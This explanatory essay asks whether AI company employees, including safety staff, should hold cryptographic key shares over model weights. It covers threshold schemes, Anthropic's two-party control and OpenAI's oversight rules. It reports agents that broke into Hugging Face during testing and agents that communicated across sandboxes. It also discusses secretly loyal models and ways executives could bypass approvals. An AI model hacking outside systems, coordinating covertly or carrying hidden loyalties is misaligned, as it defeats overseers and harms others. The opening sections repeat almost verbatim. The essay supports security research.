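# AI company employees and safety staff as keyholders over model weights

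## What would it mean for employees to hold keys to a model's weights?

Employee keyholding is an arrangement under which certain uses of an AI model need the consent of several people, some of whom work for the company that built it. Each keyholder has either part of a cryptographic key or the power to approve requests, and a protected action goes ahead only when enough of them agree. Finance uses a similar arrangement for digital assets. In a design guide from Ethereum IPTF, the keyholders are typically internal departments (operations, compliance, treasury) and outside counterparties. The idea is mostly untried for AI models, and it is an open question whether a company's own staff, particularly its safety staff, should be keyholders.

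### What the keys would protect

The keys would protect a file of numbers. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a RAND study, uses "weights" to mean all the parameters that a model learns in training. The weights are the product of all the developer's spending on data, algorithms and computing power, so anyone who copies the file gets the result without paying for it.

A copy also puts the model beyond the developer's supervision. Sella Nevo explains why in the 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. A developer can monitor what customers ask of a model on its own servers, but not what a thief does with it elsewhere. The thief can also retrain the model until it stops refusing harmful requests, and nobody can recall a copied file. Nevo and colleagues count at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable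 models of its time leaked irreversibly.

A company can lock up a model's weights by keeping them on a few secured servers, but the know-how behind them sits in documents, conversations and people's heads, as *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out. This limits what keyholders could do, because a leadership with the know-how and enough chips could train a second model to which nobody else has a key.

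### Whom the keys would keep out

The familiar danger is theft by outsiders. Nevo and colleagues identified about 38 ways to reach a company's weights, and being open to just one is usually enough to compromise its security. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter essay, frontier developers' defences are roughly adequate against criminal syndicates but not against states. The essay also describes a reported breach in April 2026, when an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access the company had given a contractor. The group reached a running model, which is less serious than taking the weights, but it got in through a person with legitimate access.

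Insider capture is a different danger: the company's own leaders, or a small group around them, use its AI to gain power that nobody outside can check. The fullest account is by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research organisation Forethought. They argue that sufficiently advanced AI could let a handful of people, or one person, seize control of a state, and they list the leaders of AI projects among the likeliest to try, next to heads of state and military officials. (Part of the reason, which Davidson also gives in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, is that AI could replace the human helpers a power-seeker now needs.)

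Two of the abuses they describe involve the weights. An executive could do strategy work or hacking with a model that lacks guardrails, the training or filters that make it refuse harmful requests. Or the executive could have a secret loyalty trained into a model, so that it appears to serve the law and the public while advancing one person's interests, and builds the same loyalty into the models it helps develop. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the most significant threat to a project's security comes from insiders, especially senior executives, who may already have the necessary permissions or may demand them. Security measures must therefore constrain even the most senior people at the company.

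This argument is about opportunity. The paper makes no claim about how many leaders would want such power, and in April 2025 it judged AI still too limited to help much with a coup. It also concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it recommends. I think its best reply, and the one most relevant to keys, concerns opportunists.

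## What would it mean for employees to hold keys to a model's weights?

Under employee keyholding, certain uses of an AI model need the consent of several people, some of whom work for the company that built it. Each keyholder has either part of a cryptographic key or the power to approve requests, and the protected action goes ahead only when enough of them agree. Finance has a version of this for digital assets. In a design guide from Ethereum IPTF, the keyholders are typically internal departments (operations, compliance, treasury) and outside counterparties. The idea is mostly untried for AI models, and the open question is whether a company's own staff, particularly those who work on safety, should be keyholders.

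### What the keys would protect

The keys would protect a file of numbers. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a study from the research organisation RAND, uses "weights" to mean all the parameters that a model learns in training. The developer spends money on data, algorithms and computing power to produce those numbers, and anyone who copies the file gets the result without that expense.

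A copy also puts the model beyond the developer's supervision. Sella Nevo explained in an interview, 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, that a developer can monitor what customers ask of a model on its own servers, but not what a thief does with the model elsewhere. The thief can also retrain the model until it stops refusing harmful requests, and nobody can recall a copied file. Nevo and colleagues count at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

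Weights are easier to lock up than the know-how behind them. A company can keep weights on a few secured servers, whereas the know-how sits in documents, conversations and people's heads, as *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out. This also limits what keyholders could do, because a leadership with the know-how and enough chips could train a second model to which nobody else has a key.

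### Whom the keys would keep out

The familiar danger is that outsiders steal the weights. Nevo and colleagues identified about 38 routes of attack, and in most cases a single open route is enough to compromise a company's security. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter essay, frontier developers' defences are roughly adequate against criminal syndicates but not against states. The same essay describes a reported breach in April 2026, when an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. Reaching a running model is less serious than taking its weights, but the group got in through access that the company had given a contractor.

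Insider capture is a different danger: the company's own leaders, or a small group within it, use its AI to gain power that nobody outside can check. The fullest account is by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, from the research organisation Forethought. They argue that sufficiently advanced AI could let a handful of people, or one person, seize control of a state, and they name the leaders of AI projects among the likeliest to try, next to heads of state and military officials. (Part of the reason, which Davidson also gives in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, is that AI could replace the human helpers a power-seeker now needs.)

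Two of the abuses that Davidson and colleagues describe involve the model's weights. An executive could use a guardrail-free model, one without the training or filters that make it refuse harmful requests, for strategy or hacking. The executive could also have a secret loyalty trained into a model, so that it appears to serve the law and the public while advancing one person's interests, and passes that loyalty on to the models it helps build. The researchers conclude that the most significant threat comes from insiders, especially senior executives, who may already have the necessary permissions or may demand them. Security must therefore hold against even the most senior people in the company.

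This argument is about opportunity, and the paper makes no claim about how many leaders would want such power. It judged AI in April 2025 still too limited to help much with a coup. It also concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it recommends. Among other replies, it argues that a leader might consider seizing power only after a model without guardrails has pointed out that this would serve his aims and has drafted a plan, so restricting access to such models could prevent the attempt. If that is right, a lock can be useful even if it can be broken, because the leader has to ask someone for access, and anyone who refuses can testify to the request.

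*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) raises a similar concern. It argues that the most advanced systems will exist first inside the companies that develop them, possibly with fewer safeguards than the public versions, and that a company could accumulate power there without anyone outside noticing. It proposes tiered access and an internal oversight board, but does not propose key shares.

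Keyholders need to do very different things to protect a model's weights from theft and from capture. The chief executive wants them to stop a thief, and the company can use its authority over staff to vet them, monitor them and replace a careless one. In an attempted capture, the chief executive is the person making the request and can use that same authority against a keyholder who refuses.

### How a key can need several people

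The company encrypts the weights with a key, which is a comparatively short number, and then splits the key rather than the weights themselves. A small example shows how to split a number so that any two of three people can rebuild it, while one alone learns nothing about it.

Let the secret be 7. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a second number at random, say 3, and writes down the line f(x) = 7 + 3x. All the arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. The three shares are points on this line:

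- f(1) = 10
- f(2) = 13, which leaves 2
- f(3) = 16, which leaves 5

Two points determine a line. Suppose the first and third keyholders agree to act. The line goes from 10 to 5 over two steps, a change of −5, which is the same as 6 modulo 11, so the slope is 3. Subtracting 3 from 10 to go back one step gives f(0) = 7, the secret.

The first keyholder alone knows only that the line passes through 10 at x = 1. A secret of 0 fits if the slope is 10, a secret of 1 fits if the slope is 9, and each of the other nine possible secrets also fits with exactly one slope. Because the slope was chosen at random, the share gives no information about which secret is correct. Real keys need much larger numbers, and a higher threshold needs a curve with more terms, but the principle is the same.

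In general, a t-of-n threshold scheme lets any t of the n keyholders authorize an action. Blocking the action takes n − t + 1 refusals, which leaves fewer than t willing keyholders. That means two refusals in the 2-of-3 example, three in a 5-of-7 scheme, and one in a 7-of-7 scheme. A lost share or an unreachable keyholder has the same effect as a refusal, so a company that sets t high to guard against capture risks locking itself out by accident.

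Under this rule, a token number of shares also gives employees little power. If two employees hold one share each in a 3-of-5 scheme and the leadership can count on the other three, the leadership can unlock the weights even if both employees refuse.

### A share and an approval are different things

In much of what is called joint control, software holds the weights and releases them once a second person clicks to approve, without any key being split. This can be a good safeguard, but an administrator can change the list of approvers, lower the number required or use an emergency account, and the administrator's boss can order any of these. If the key is split and a needed share is missing, a chief executive can't obtain it by giving an administrator such an order. The executive has to persuade or coerce the person who holds the share, or find a way around the encryption.

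Employees' control over the weights can be bypassed. In the example, whoever chose the numbers 7 and 3 permanently knows the secret, as does anyone who secretly records the result when two holders combine their shares. An unencrypted copy of the weights on a forgotten server would let someone use the model without any keys. Engineers can partly address these problems. *Key ceremonies quorum approvals*, a personal blog post on guarding digital assets, describes a procedure in which a tamper-resistant device generates the key internally and never reveals it in readable form. The encrypted backup is useless without the cards that several administrators hold. Ethereum IPTF recommends threshold signing, in which holders authorise an action jointly, for cases where the key must never exist in one place. Someone the leadership does not control would still have to check that the company had set all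 this up honestly.

Published guidance does not always insist on the distinction between holding part of a key and approving a request. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft on protecting AI models from the most capable states. It requires two authorised people for sensitive operations on the weights, and accepts either split cryptographic knowledge or an approval workflow. A well-defended workflow may be enough against a foreign intelligence service, but it is much weaker against the company's leaders, who employ the workflow's administrators.

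### What a key could govern

A company could require keys for at least four actions, and they are not equally easy to guard.

- Copying weights out of the servers where they normally sit. Honest work seldom calls for this, so asking for several consents would cost little.
- Opening a guardrail-free model. Davidson and colleagues suggest "multi-party permissions" here, and add that a company could avoid training such models in the first place.
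- Retraining. This is the awkward one. Researchers fine-tune models (adjust them with a little further training) as a matter of routine, and as the same authors note, any fine-tuning run could produce a model that breaks the original rules. If keyholders had to consent to every run they would soon consent without looking. If they consented only to large runs, a small one could remove the guardrails.
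- Moving weights to a new site. Thiergart and colleagues would confine weights to isolated networks, each inside a single facility, and have large transfers between them travel on encrypted physical media. Decrypting the shipment at the far end is a natural point at which to ask for keys.

All four are moments of opening or change. Between them, a key gives its holder very little control, because chips cannot compute on encrypted weights. Thiergart and colleagues note that sensitive data must be unencrypted during computation. Once the weights are loaded and running, the keyholders have nothing left to withhold. Someone who consented in January for a stated safety test cannot use their key to stop the same running model from doing something else in March.

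Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* describes a prototype that avoids this problem. The model runs inside a secure enclave, a protected area of the hardware, which checks with a separate server before answering each request. A custodian operates that server and can limit the number of queries. If the custodian shuts the server down, the model stops answering. Employees could in principle be the custodians, and the model would then need their continuing consent to run. But this is a vendor's account of its own prototype, and the design works only if the enclave is secure. Thiergart and colleagues warn that the threat models for commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks. The chips' protections are therefore not designed to stop a chief executive who can send engineers into the data centre.

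### Which employees

At least three kinds of employee could hold keys. One is security staff, who run the systems that protect weights, code and networks. They are the obvious choice for guarding against theft, since they already handle keys and are used to being on call. But their job is to check that a request is authentic, not to judge its purpose, so a request from the chief executive would usually pass even if its purpose were illegitimate.

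Safety staff, who study, test or limit the dangers of the company's models, are better placed than most other employees to judge what a copy without guardrails would make possible and whether the stated reason for opening one makes sense. But they are a fairly small group, their managers decide who joins it, and colleagues who want to ship a product may see a safety team with a veto as a faction.

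The third possibility is to choose holders from the whole workforce, perhaps by lot or by election. This would make it harder for a leader to fill the role with allies. However, most of the people chosen would know less about the model, and giving part of a key to staff with no security training is in tension with the advice of Nevo and colleagues to reduce the number of people authorised to access the weights. That objection is not decisive, because one share of a key does not give its holder access, but each extra holder is one more person for a thief to bribe or deceive.

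The main dispute over all three kinds is whether employees' knowledge outweighs their ties to the company. Supporters argue that staff are close enough to the work to recognise a false pretext, and can answer within minutes when a real emergency requires opening the weights. An outsider would have to rely on a briefing, probably one written by the leadership. Critics answer that the leadership also pays these employees, promotes them and can dismiss them, and that much of their wealth may be in company stock. Even without a threat, employees who admire their chief executive may willingly hand over their key shares, and then five keyholders give no more protection than one.

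No developer appears to have given employees key shares meant to constrain its own leadership, though a company could do so without announcing it. There also appears to be no published proposal for such an arrangement, and the closest proposals each include only part of it. Thiergart and colleagues propose the most similar mechanism, in which at least one "custodian", an employee with the highest of five levels of vetting, must take part in any dual authorisation for operations on the weights. However, they are mainly concerned with foreign states, and they let the company define which actions need two people. Davidson and colleagues do address threats from the leadership, but they do not specify who should hold the permissions. *A red line and oversight framework for government AI*, a proposal on the Alignment Forum, would set up a seven-member review body, including six employees, to examine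 a company's government contracts. The proposal does not cover weights, and the body could only issue findings, so the leadership would still decide whether to sign.

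## What approvals do employees already give, and whom do they guard against?

Employees at Anthropic need a colleague's consent to access the company's model weights. Anthropic recommended this rule in 2023 and reported in 2025 that it had adopted it. The 2025 report describes the process in enough detail to follow a request from start to finish. Anthropic also specified which insiders it expected its security to stop, and the group is smaller than a reader might assume.

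### One request under two-party control

In Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023), the company recommended "two-party control" for every system that developers use to build, train, host or deploy the most advanced models. It compared the rule to a vault that opens only when two people use two keys. Suppose that a researcher needs to look at a model's weights because a saved copy will not load. Under the 2023 design, her request has four steps:

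1. She starts without access, because nobody has permanent access to the critical systems.
2. She asks for access and gives a business reason.
3. A coworker approves or refuses.
4. If the coworker approves, she gets in for a limited time and afterwards has to ask again.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a stricter version for weights. The researcher must identify herself with a physical security key, so a thief who has only her password can't get access. The second person must approve each request when it is made, rather than several in advance. The permission also expires automatically, so a forgotten one doesn't stay open for months.

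None of this helps if someone can get to the weights another way. For example, an engineer could add a few lines to software that already reads the weights so that it sends them elsewhere. Plans from October 2024 on Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026) would make that harder by requiring review of production code. They also include research tools that work without direct access to the weights, so that fewer people have to ask for it. The 2025 measures add limits on how fast data can leave the servers. Because the weights are very large files, these limits give security staff time to notice a theft.

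Putting the rule into practice has taken years. In 2025 Anthropic still listed "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls among the things to reduce. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an effort begun in April 2026 that, among other things, cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems holding weights or customer data. It gives no figures, but some accounts apparently still had such access nearly three years after the company recommended that nobody should.

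The same post reports that Anthropic's automated monitors flagged flawed training environments, and that human reviewers dismissed some of the warnings as false alarms. Reviewing those warnings is different from approving access requests, but a coworker who sees dozens of legitimate requests for every bad one could easily slip into the same habit of assuming nothing is wrong.

Other safeguards reduce the number of people who can ask. In their RAND study, Nevo and colleagues advise developers to keep all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, authorise fewer people to access them, and run a programme against insider threats. Google DeepMind follows the related principle of least privilege, which gives each employee only the access the job requires. But these measures do not settle who decides what a job requires, and a chief executive can usually claim that his own job requires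 broad access.

### Which insiders the rules cover

Two-party control was one of more than 100 new security measures under Anthropic's ASL-3 standard. Anthropic adopted the standard in May 2025 for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training produce weapons of mass destruction. The standard required the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Those attackers included criminal groups, corporate espionage teams and internal employees.

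A footnote then narrowed the promise about employees. In it Anthropic distinguished two kinds of risk:

- **Basic insider risk** comes from an insider who has neither permanent nor time-limited access to systems that process model weights.
- **Sophisticated insider risk** comes from an insider who has permanent access to those systems, or who can request time-limited access.

Anthropic committed to robust controls against basic insiders and put sophisticated insiders out of scope. "Sophisticated" refers to access, not skill. The researcher with the broken file is a sophisticated insider because she can file a request. So the people who use two-party control are, by definition, people Anthropic did not promise to stop under the standard. The control still applies to them and may well stop them, but the company did not count on it. The definition also leaves out authority, so a chief executive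 with no access of his own would count as a basic insider even if he could order any sophisticated insider to act for him.

Until May 14, 2025, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", a much smaller group. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the weapons scenario involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, who were more likely to get one through a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model past its safeguards) than through theft. The few employees who might be able to steal the weights did not add much to that risk. For the policy's threshold on automated AI research, the company's worry was sabotage by the AI systems themselves.

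This argument seems reasonable for amateur weapon-makers, but it has little bearing on insider capture, where a single person with access may be enough. When Anthropic announced the new protections, it said it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders, among other protections.

People also disagree about who counts as an "insider". Habryka wrote on LessWrong, the forum he runs, that Anthropic's models also run in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. With a senior executive's backing, an espionage team at one of those companies could get physical access to the machines, and Anthropic had promised in its policy to protect against corporate espionage teams. He put the chance that one of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at only about 6%, but he objected that Anthropic had promised more than it could deliver.

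An Anthropic employee replied that the scenario was out of scope, because people with access at a partner company could be insiders too. Habryka thought that almost nobody outside Anthropic would read "insider" that way. He estimated that there were 50 to 100 sophisticated insiders on the ordinary reading and 2,000 to 3,000 on Anthropic's. The employee doubted the larger figure and had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights themselves. But the footnote refers to access to *systems that process* the weights, and the employee asked around without finding out why Anthropic had worded it like that. The two never agreed on which reading was the unusual one. Anyone designing a scheme for employee keyholders would also have to decide who counts as an insider, since a cloud provider's technician with physical access to the machine might not need a key.

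The current policy, version 3.4 of July 2026, no longer sorts insiders into these two groups. It contains a much more demanding standard for a later stage of AI development, when models could replace all of a company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or automated research had doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic argues that a developer should then be able to make a strong case that even malicious insiders with the highest access could not get significant help towards causing a catastrophe. This would probably require controls or monitoring that restrict everyone "up to and including the company's CEO".

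That is an unusually plain acknowledgement by a developer of the threat from senior insiders. However, Anthropic lists it among its "ambitious industry-wide recommendations", which it says it cannot commit to following on its own. For the same stage, Anthropic itself plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for, among other things, concerning behaviour by insiders. Such logs could expose a chief executive's misconduct if someone he can't dismiss can read them.

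Anthropic also promises that if it has, or is about to have, a model this capable, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument along the lines of the recommendations and delay its work as needed until it has that argument. The promise lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead.

### The same rule, two requests

Theft by a lone employee is a plausible worry. CNA's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says* reports an arrest in October 2026, though OpenAI had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed weights. Suppose first that a researcher wants to steal the weights and sell them. The researcher has to invent a reason that convinces a coworker, who may know the project and can ask why the experiment needs the raw weights. If the coworker refuses, there is now a witness.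 If the coworker approves, the researcher still has to get a very large file past the limits on outgoing data before the permission runs out. To succeed, the researcher needs a careless colleague or an accomplice, and probably some luck.

Two-party control works well here because the researcher has no power over the person he asks. Its main weakness against lone insiders is that it covers only the weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors exploited a flaw in 2026 to obtain an access key for Anthropic's running models, and used models outside their assigned work. Nobody took any weights, but the route required no coworker's approval and stayed open for several weeks.

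Now suppose the chief executive uses the proper channel to request a copy of the model without guardrails, saying it is for a confidential evaluation for a government customer. The second person, an engineer several levels below him, finds that the request meets the rule's criteria. To refuse, the engineer would have to conclude that the chief executive is lying or that the purpose is illegitimate, and then say so to his boss's boss.

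If the engineer refuses, the chief executive can ask someone else, or tell administrators to change the approver, the rule or its exceptions. Under Anthropic's published 2024 plans, a council sponsored by executive leadership would oversee the security programme, so an administrator who objected could not expect much help from it. Nothing suggests that Anthropic's chief executive has tried any of this. Any company where the approvers work for the person making the request would have the same difficulty.

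Anthropic says it requires approval from "a second party" but does not specify who qualifies. If 30 employees can all approve one another's requests, the arrangement is 2-of-30: the person asking, plus any one of the other 29. A request is blocked for good only if all 29 refuse. Suppose, for illustration, that each colleague has an independent 5% chance of approving an improper request. Someone who can ask only one colleague succeeds 5% of the time, while someone who can ask all 29 succeeds about 77% of the time. A chief executive can keep asking because each request to a subordinate looks like ordinary delegation, whereas a researcher who tried this would be reported by the first or second person he asked.

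Naming one particular approver would fix the arithmetic and turn the rule into 2-of-2, but then everything depends on who chooses that person.

Even so, two-party control makes things harder for a chief executive, because he needs at least one other person and the request leaves a trace. Under the current policy, Anthropic must also keep its practices in line with the safeguards it has described or report noteworthy deviations, generally in its next Risk Report, an assessment it publishes every three to six months. The chief executive is one of the two people who approve that report, but at least 200 employees receive it without redactions. One of them might notice an omission, though possibly months after the weights were copied.

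### Who can overrule safety staff on a release

Safety staff have a more formal role in deciding whether a model is safe to release, and the two developers with the most explicit public rules give them different amounts of power.

At OpenAI the role is advisory, and the *Preparedness Framework* assigns it to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders from several departments. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group reviews the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards, assesses the remaining risk, and advises whether the model is safe enough to deploy. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The leadership can therefore release a model against the group's advice unless the board intervenes.

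The board's committee is at least somewhat separate from management. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reported in April 2025 that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was no longer a member. It also noted that OpenAI had not named the members of the advisory group in the framework, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how many are safety staff. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and in August the company announced that it would revise the framework.

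Anthropic gives one employee something closer to a key. Its Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, and their duties include approving decisions to develop or deploy models. Under the current policy, the officer and the chief executive together make the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any plans that depend on it. If both must agree, which is the natural reading, the officer has a veto. But Anthropic has no published rule for what happens when the two disagree. The policy also does not specify who appoints the officer or who can remove them, and the veto would be much weaker if the chief executive could replace the officer.

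The chief executive can't abolish the officer's post alone, because changes to the policy need the board's approval. The board must also consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that chooses some of the directors and has no financial stake in the company. On ordinary risk decisions, though, the board and the Trust are told the result but don't vote. Under the 2024 version of the policy, the chief executive and the officer were to share a decision to deploy with both bodies "before moving forward" (Anthropic, 2024). Under the current version, they are to share their decisions promptly after approving a Risk Report. Both bodies must explicitly approve a decision only when the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that other companies' models pose the risk anyway. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to demand an outside review.

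Employees who think the company is breaking the policy can report it, anonymously if they wish, and Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation. If a complaint is about the officer's conduct, at least one board member must receive it. The policy has no such rule for complaints about the chief executive, although the board receives quarterly updates on reports of noncompliance.

None of these release powers gives control over the weights. A leader who wants a private model without guardrails has no reason to release it, so he might never have to consult an advisory group. The companies' rules do cover internal models to some extent. OpenAI requires safeguards during development for models at its highest risk level, Critical, whether or not it plans to release them. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover some models that it uses only internally, and if it determines that such a model poses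 significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. But the model may be in use throughout that period.

OpenAI employees also have a newer power to pause the activity of models that are already running. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded by isolating risky work from the internet, reducing standing privileges and monitoring its models more closely. When the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. If the teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

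Here the staff do not have to prove that something is wrong, because a pause is the default when they are unsure. They can also stop work, which a release committee cannot do once a model is running. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused some of its training for two weeks after the incident and held back a large training run until August 28. However, the company itself chose that longer pause, and nothing in either post would prevent the leadership from restarting work that staff had stopped. The new monitoring looks for models that exceed their permissions, so it would probably not detect an executive who uses a model with full permission for a purpose he has misdescribed.

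## What do employees know that outside keyholders would not?

The argument for giving keys to employees is mostly about knowledge and speed. It has three premises:

1. Nobody can judge a request for the weights without context, such as which tests are under way and what such requests normally look like.
2. Employees have this context, and outsiders mostly don't.
3. Employees can use it before the moment passes.

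If all three premises are true, a group of keyholders made up only of outsiders would often be guessing, so at least some keyholders should be employees. The argument also holds only if an employee who sees something wrong is willing to refuse, and none of the premises guarantees that.

### A request at 11:40 at night

Suppose the keyholders receive a message late one night. The chief executive's office wants to open a version of the newest model without guardrails for "urgent testing". According to the message, a customer has found a jailbreak, and the company needs to know by morning how much harm the model could do if it stopped refusing. The keyholders have an hour to answer.

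The story is hard to dismiss because companies often open such models for good reasons. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used a "railfree" version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its June evaluation. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* mentions that researchers often use "helpful-only" variants to evaluate models. A keyholder who refused every such request would block much safety work.

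Here is what three possible keyholders could check within the hour:

| Question | Safety researcher | Security engineer | Outside trustee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the chief executive's office really send this? | Can phone someone there | Can check the login and the device | Can phone the chief executive |
| Has anyone planned the test? | Can ask the team that would run it | Can see whether anyone has reserved machines | Can ask the company for the plan |
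| Would a version already in use do the job? | Probably knows | Can see which versions are running | Needs a technical adviser |
| Could someone copy the weights from the test machines? | May know the usual set-up | Can check the network settings | Has to take the company's word |
| Has another keyholder refused? | Can ask colleagues | Can read the approval log | Can phone the others |
| Does the board know of an emergency? | Unlikely to find out | Unlikely to find out | Can phone a director |

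The two employees do better than the trustee on most of these questions, though an engineer would be unlikely to phone a director at midnight. The trustee's weakest check is asking for the plan, because someone who fabricated an emergency could also fabricate a plan.

A rough calculation shows how much a good check helps. Suppose one urgent request in 200 is a pretext. The safety researcher asks the team that would run the test, and nobody there has heard of it. Suppose this happens with 5% of honest requests, because people forget to tell each other things, and with 80% of pretexts. The team's answer then multiplies the odds of a pretext, initially 1 to 199, by 80/5, or 16, which raises the chance from 0.5% to about 7%. If the security engineer independently finds something equally suspicious, the odds rise 16-fold again, and the chance reaches about 56%.

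After one bad answer, the request is still probably honest, so it makes sense to wait and ask more questions. After two, a refusal is easy to defend. A trustee who can't make either check must still put the chance of a dishonest request at 0.5%, and will find it hard to justify delaying an emergency test.

Much of the employees' advantage in the table comes from access to logs and systems, which a company could also give to an outsider. Familiarity with how the company usually works is harder to provide. The researcher may know that the jailbreak team always circulates its plans a day ahead, or that the chief executive's office has never made a request like this before.

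### What OpenAI's staff noticed

There is decent evidence that employees notice problems early. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, New York Times, September 29, 2026) reports that two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. The employees worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security protocols.

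The executives read the warning, answered it and went ahead, which the reporters describe as ignoring it. The reporters saw the messages, so the warning is better documented than the wider claim, from unnamed staff, that the company repeatedly dismissed such concerns. An OpenAI spokesman told them that the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them, but recognises "a need to move faster".

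According to Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, a team at the company also noticed that agents working on independent tasks in different sandboxes (isolated test environments) were communicating with each other.

Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a November 2026 story carried by The Indian Express, that some OpenAI staff had raised concerns about security even before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. They took these concerns to top leaders and the board, and some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. Three people also said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including sandboxes, and that employees often modified those tools without always testing the changes. An outside keyholder would have struggled to learn about these practices.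 OpenAI says that it now reviews its internal tools regularly, and one source told Reuters that in August the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work.

These stories show that some employees knew about relevant weaknesses well before the public did. We can't tell from them how often a worried employee is right, because people have an obvious reason to tell reporters about the warnings that came true, and nobody has published a count of the warnings at OpenAI that didn't.

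According to Transformer, the models that attacked Hugging Face included a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails. If opening that version had required keys, and enough keyholders had shared the two employees' worry, they could have refused until someone fixed the monitoring. But the executives were trying to meet a release date, not to seize power. Employees who can recognise that a test is badly monitored may still miss an illegitimate purpose behind a well-monitored one.

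An outside keyholder could also know about incidents that the public does not. In April 2023, OpenAI executives told staff that a hacker had broken into the company's internal messaging systems and stolen details about the design of its technology. The public learned of it about 15 months later from a New York Times story, reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). But the executives had also told the board, so a trustee with a director's right to information would have known long before the public did.

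### Who uncovers corporate fraud

Research on corporate fraud offers a larger sample. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examines who first revealed fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004.

They began with 2,171 securities class actions, reasoning that lawyers sue after almost any bad shock to a share price, so the suits would miss few important frauds. They kept domestic companies with at least $750 million in assets, and excluded suits that judges had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million. Further exclusions left 216 cases. These are alleged frauds, since the companies settled before any verdict and almost never admitted wrongdoing.

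For each case, Dyck and colleagues searched about 800 news articles to find who prompted the revelation. They applied this test strictly, crediting the exposure of Enron to the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than to Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the press called the whistleblower.

Employees uncovered 17% of the cases. Auditors uncovered 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator that polices this kind of fraud, uncovered 7%. Journalists uncovered 13%, as did regulators outside the financial markets. The researchers' explanation is that staff come across evidence of fraud in their ordinary work, while a securities regulator has to look for it. This fits the case for employee keyholders well. Access to inside information made someone 15 percentage points more likely to detect a fraud.

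That effect became statistically indistinguishable from zero when the researchers gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements. They conclude that the effort of gathering information is a barrier mainly in smaller cases, because outsiders will make that effort when enough is at stake. This may weaken the claim that keyholders need to be insiders, since misuse of a frontier model could have very high stakes, but I don't think the finding transfers that easily. A journalist investigating a large fraud may have months and many published accounts to work with, while the keyholders in the example have an hour and the company has published nothing about the test.

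In many of the cases outside the 17%, someone inside the company probably knew about the fraud and kept quiet, because a company can hardly commit a large fraud without any of its employees knowing. Some of these employees may instead have secretly tipped off a journalist, in which case the 17% figure understates what employees did. Employees had reason to keep quiet, since 82% of the whistleblowers who gave their names alleged that they had lost their jobs, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly changed.

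In healthcare, employees uncovered 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in all other industries. The researchers attribute much of the difference to a federal law that gives whistleblowers 15% to 30% of the money the government recovers from companies that defraud it. Employees in other industries probably knew roughly as much about fraud but had less reason to report it.

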